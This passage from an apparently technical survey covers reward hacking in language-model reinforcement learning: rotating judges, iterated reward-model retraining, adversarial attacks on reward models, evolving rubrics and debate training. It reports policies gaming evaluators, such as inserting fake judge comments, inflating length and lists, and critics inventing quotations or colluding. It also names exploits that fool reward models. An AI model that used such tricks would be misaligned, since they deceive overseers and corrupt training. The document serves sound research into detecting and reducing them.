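|---|---|---|---|
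| Fixed at 0.7 | 0.59 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Redrawn between 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.55 | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Redrawn between 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 25% | almost none |
| Fixed at 0.35 | 0.25 | 2.4% | almost none |

Redrawing the limit within a narrow band prevents most of the real violations and has little downside. Redrawing it across the whole range is much harder to justify, because a fixed limit of 0.35 keeps the policy at the same level with a tenth as many rejections. The fixed limit's one disadvantage is that the policy would move up toward 0.35 if its draws became more precise.

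The evaluator also has to change the limit faster than the policy can learn it, or the policy can get stuck beyond a later limit. If a limit of 0.7 stayed in place for about 500 updates, the policy would climb from 0.25 to 0.59. If the limit then dropped to 0.3, the evaluator would reject every draw, all the advantages would be zero, and the policy would stay at 0.59.

Moving a limit doesn't help when the judge scores a wrong answer as right. To catch such answers, developers need judges that make different errors.

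### Rotating or combining judges

Developers could pick a judge at random from a fixed set for each output. *AgentTune* (2026) describes a toolkit for training agents that use software tools. The toolkit applies a similar method to the judge's instructions, picking a prompt at random on each call so that a policy can't fit any single prompt.

Even if the evaluator changes during training, the policy can still fit the average of its versions. A policy gradient adds up the effects of many rewards, so it favors behavior that scores well on average. Suppose three judges apply limits of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The evaluator has a fixed limit of 0.6 if it uses the strictest verdict and 0.7 if it goes by the majority. If it picks one of the three judges at random, a policy that could choose its level exactly would again stop at 0.6, because a level of 0.7 would lower its average reward from 0.60 to 0.30.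 In each case the policy is trained against one unchanging rule, though it may not be the rule of any single judge.

Combining judges can still make the rule better, since one judge may reject what another wrongly accepts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this with groups of five reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into several reward models. On ordinary data, reward models of the same size were about equally accurate. But two built from different starting models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

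This variety helped the reward models pick better summaries. The researchers used the largest reward models to choose among several summaries from one policy, then compared the chosen summaries with that policy's ordinary ones. The chosen summary won 85 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87 percent with five that shared a starting model, and 90 percent with five that did not. Taking the lowest of the five scores generally worked less well than taking the mean or median.

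Reinforcement learning against the groups still led to exploitation, because all five members gave high scores to some of the same features. In the human comparison data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training, about 50 percent of the policy's answers were lists. In another task, the policy's summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves a policy toward unfamiliar kinds of output, where all the reward models can be wrong in the same direction. Disagreement between the models can't be used to detect such errors.

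*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had reached a more optimistic conclusion about such groups, but it used simulated preferences, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) later tested a more varied group of judges, averaging the verdicts of four language models from different developers on grade-school math. The policy's accuracy still fell after an initial rise, while its reward kept rising.

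### Retraining the evaluator on the policy's latest outputs

A fixed set of judges never corrects the mistakes its members share. Developers can correct some of these mistakes by asking people to judge the policy's latest outputs and retraining the evaluator on their judgments.

Suppose people accept pressure up to 0.7, but a reward model trained on their early judgments puts the limit at 0.8. The policy's mean climbs to about 0.69, which puts about 43 percent of its outputs above 0.7. When people judge a sample of these outputs, they reject many that the reward model accepted. A reward model retrained on those judgments should put the limit close to 0.7, and the policy's mean then falls back to 0.59. Retraining corrects the policy's behavior by giving it more accurate information about the limit, which is the opposite of what developers wanted if they hoped to conceal it.

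The benefit of changing the evaluator depends on how quickly its flaws are repaired compared with how quickly the policy finds them. The policy can find them quickly. In Wang's experiments, small policies needed only about 13 to 49 training steps to get their judges to accept 30 percent of the wrong answers the judges would initially have rejected. At 64 outputs per step, that is roughly 800 to 3,100 outputs.

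Repair is slower because people can check only a small share of the outputs. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a flaw that the evaluator always accepts. A policy that writes 256 outputs per step would be rewarded for the flaw about 256 times in 1,000 steps, which may be enough to make the flaw spread. People who checked a sample of 1,000 outputs would come across about one example, so they would probably notice the flaw only after the policy had begun to exploit it.

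Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, updated the evaluator over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered each of 1,000 prompts twice, and a large reward model standing in for human raters picked the better answer. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model, the evaluator, on these choices and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

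In the first round, heavy training drove the policy's scores from the stand-in below zero. By the fourth round, these scores stayed positive even under heavy training and were closer to the scores from the small reward model. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth under every design.

The details of the repair mattered:

- Training each new reward model on the choices from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. A likely reason is that a reward model trained only on recent outputs can lose its ability to recognize older tricks.
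- Averaging the reward models from successive rounds added little.
- Restarting the policy from its original version each time was the most reliable approach. When the researchers continued from the last round's policy instead, it could not recover from earlier exploitation.

The last result means that repairing the evaluator does not necessarily fix the policy, because a policy that has concentrated on one kind of output may rarely produce the alternatives the new evaluator would reward.

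### Looking for flaws before the policy does

Developers can train a separate model to attack the evaluator, which helps them find its errors before the policy does. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) rewarded such an attacker for answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. When the two models disagreed this strongly, the answer was usually bad.

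The researchers attacked three leading reward models. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred the attacker's answer to an ordinary one but a human judge preferred the ordinary one.

| Reward model (billions of parameters) | Answers that scored too high | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork (27) | Repeated the prompt | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron (70) | Had gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% |
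| Nemotron-4 (340) | Had no punctuation | 79% |

When a large language model replaced the human judges, it classified only 24 percent of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as successful, so developers who relied on it would have missed most of the problem.

The researchers repaired a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an attacker's answer marked as worse than an ordinary one. This needed no new human labels. After two rounds of attack and repair, the attacker no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones.

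The method used about three times as much computing power as standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the attacker's answers were too similar to each other. Bukharin and colleagues also note that the attacker can miss a flaw that both reward models share, because it searches for disagreement between them. So a failed attack is good evidence that the repair fixed the flaws this attacker could find, but weak evidence that no flaws remain.

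### Rubrics that change with the policy

When a judge applies a rubric, developers can change the criteria without retraining the judge. They usually do this because old criteria stop being useful. Once all of a policy's answers to a question meet a criterion, that criterion no longer affects their relative scores, so it provides no training signal for GRPO.

*RARE* (2026) replaces such criteria with new ones that target the remaining differences in quality. The judge then rescores the same answers before the policy is updated, so the policy cannot exploit the old criteria further. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains a second model to write the rubrics and alternates between training that model and the policy, depending on how informative the rewards are.

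*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) updated both the policy and the rubric writer at every step. The policy wrote several answers to a medical question, the rubric writer wrote several rubrics, and a judge scored every answer with every rubric. The policy's reward was its average score. The rubric writer received a higher reward if its rubrics separated the answers clearly, covered different qualities, resembled a reference rubric prepared in advance, and helped the policy revise its answers.

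With a 4-billion-parameter model, this method beat training on the fixed reference rubrics on all four benchmarks. Each experiment ran only once, and the same language model served as judge in training and testing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning that judge's mistakes, which new rubrics do not remove.

### A critic that trains alongside the policy

In *debate training*, a second player, the critic, points out flaws in each answer before the judge decides. The judge can stay the same throughout training because the critic adapts to the policy's latest ways of exploiting the judge's errors.

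*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on difficult competition-style math problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the rewards. The policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to play both the solver and the critic. The judge, the smaller Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the solver's answer was correct. If six votes favored the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

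The researchers compared debate to training on the judge's verdicts alone and to training on the correct answers. The table shows each method's best accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the other two methods, which is only 2 percentage points. The larger benefit came later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the reward kept rising, but with the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

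Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, the solver did not learn to insert these comments, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

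In preliminary tests, debate with critics that didn't learn did no better than the judge alone. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together form another fixed evaluator, so the policy can learn its weaknesses too.

The critic also exploited the judge. Without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticism and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate with current models will usually lead the critic to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

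The problem got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to under 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations from the solver's answer. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level the normal judge had reached without a reply.

In a blog post that shares its title with their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong training will exploit any fixed source of reward unless developers add something to prevent it. Debate can prevent it, but only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Models that already shared a hidden goal might cooperate to fool the judge.

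The evidence is also mixed. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar study from the same year in which debate raised accuracy but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections. They suspect that the study's math problems were too easy for the starting model, which led the researchers to limit how long the model could reason. Both studies used problems with definite answers, so neither shows how debate would work for advice or essays.

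### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Debate is appealing in theory because training might reach an *equilibrium*, where neither the policy nor its critic can earn more by changing its strategy alone. No trick would then earn the policy more against its current critic than it already earns.

This guarantee is about rewards, and it leads to correct answers only if the judge can use the criticism well. Suppose the judge accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones even after the most effective criticism. The policy then earns much more reward by being right. But if the critic can persuade the judge to reject everything, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, and the policy has no reason at equilibrium to prefer right ones. The experiments without a word limit came close to this.

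Training may also fail to reach an equilibrium. Suppose a policy can use flaw A or flaw B, and the critic can check for only one at a time. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that use A, and q the share of the critic's checks that look for A. A flawed answer passes when the critic checks for the other flaw, which happens with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

The policy's gradient is 1 − 2q, so it uses A more when the critic checks for A less than half the time. The critic's gradient is 2p − 1, so it checks for A more when the policy uses A more than half the time. The equilibrium is at p = q = 0.5, but the two sides circle it. With step size η, each simultaneous update multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 4η², so they slowly move further away.

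At the equilibrium, each flaw passes half the time, so an honest answer that passes 60 percent of the time would do better. During a cycle, however, the critic might check for flaw A only 30 percent of the time. Flaw A would then pass 70 percent of the time and beat the honest answer.

Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by matching solvers with critics from slightly earlier or later in training. They found no clear sign of them, and both sides seemed to stop improving after about 40 percent of the run. The lack of visible cycles is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the two sides had reached an equilibrium, because they may have just stopped finding improvements.

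*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) shows that progress in improving a *classifier* can stall even when people find all its mistakes. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, as an evaluator does when it accepts or rejects answers. In the paper's model, developers add the mistakes to the training data, train a new classifier, and repeat. The final decision is a majority vote of all the classifiers.

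If every classifier learned its data perfectly, three rounds would eliminate all errors, because no two classifiers would make the same mistake. Real classifiers make some errors even on their training data. If that error rate is ε, three rounds reduce the error of the vote to roughly ε², so 10 percent would become about 1 percent, ignoring constants. More rounds may not help after that, since later classifiers can get cases wrong that earlier ones got right. A more complicated design with nine rounds reduces the error to roughly ε³.

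Wrong labels make things worse because no classifier can predict a random label. Those cases keep turning up as mistakes, so the repairs concentrate on them. In simulations with images and sentence pairs, the error leveled off above zero even though a perfect classifier existed.

Updating the evaluator helps in practice. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), online workers spent 20 rounds writing examples to fool a language model. Their success rate fell over time when the researchers kept updating the model, but stayed about the same when the researchers did not update it. Other workers checked the labels, so the updates were based on reasonably reliable data.

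### What guides the repairs

Retraining and adversarial training both need a better source of judgment than the current evaluator. Otherwise, the evaluator can keep changing without getting closer to the standard developers intend.

Suppose an evaluator in the pressure example changes its limit only to separate the policy's outputs as clearly as possible. With accept-or-reject verdicts, that means accepting half of them, so the evaluator always sets the limit at the policy's current mean. At a mean of 0.25 and a spread of 0.05, the expected gradient is about −5.5. Training lowers the mean, the evaluator lowers the limit to match, and this repeats until the mean approaches 0. This happens even if the developers would accept anything up to 0.7, because their preferences don't affect the process.

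Ding and colleagues tested a less extreme case by removing the reference rubrics from their method. The rubric writer still earned rewards for separating answers, covering different qualities and helping the policy revise, but its own rubrics now measured whether the revisions were better. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model. Scores on the first two benchmarks are the percentage of available points earned, and scores on the third are the percentage of instructions the model followed completely.

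| Training | Medical questions like those in training | A different set of medical questions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| After imitation training, before reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Changing rubrics, with references | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Changing rubrics, without references | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

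Without the references, the changing rubrics still produced most of the gain on questions like those in training. On the other two benchmarks, the policy scored slightly lower than it had before reinforcement learning, and far lower than the policy trained with references. Imitation training had caused much of the drop from the original model, but only the method with references reversed the drop.

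The guide can also be a measured outcome instead of a person or a written standard. *ARCO* (2026) trains an evaluator to score each step of an agent's work, and requires the scores to add up to the outcome the agent achieved. This ties the scores to a result the evaluator can't change, but it works only if the measured outcome is what developers care about.

Even reliable corrections help little if they don't reach the evaluator. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the unchanged judge of the right verdict.
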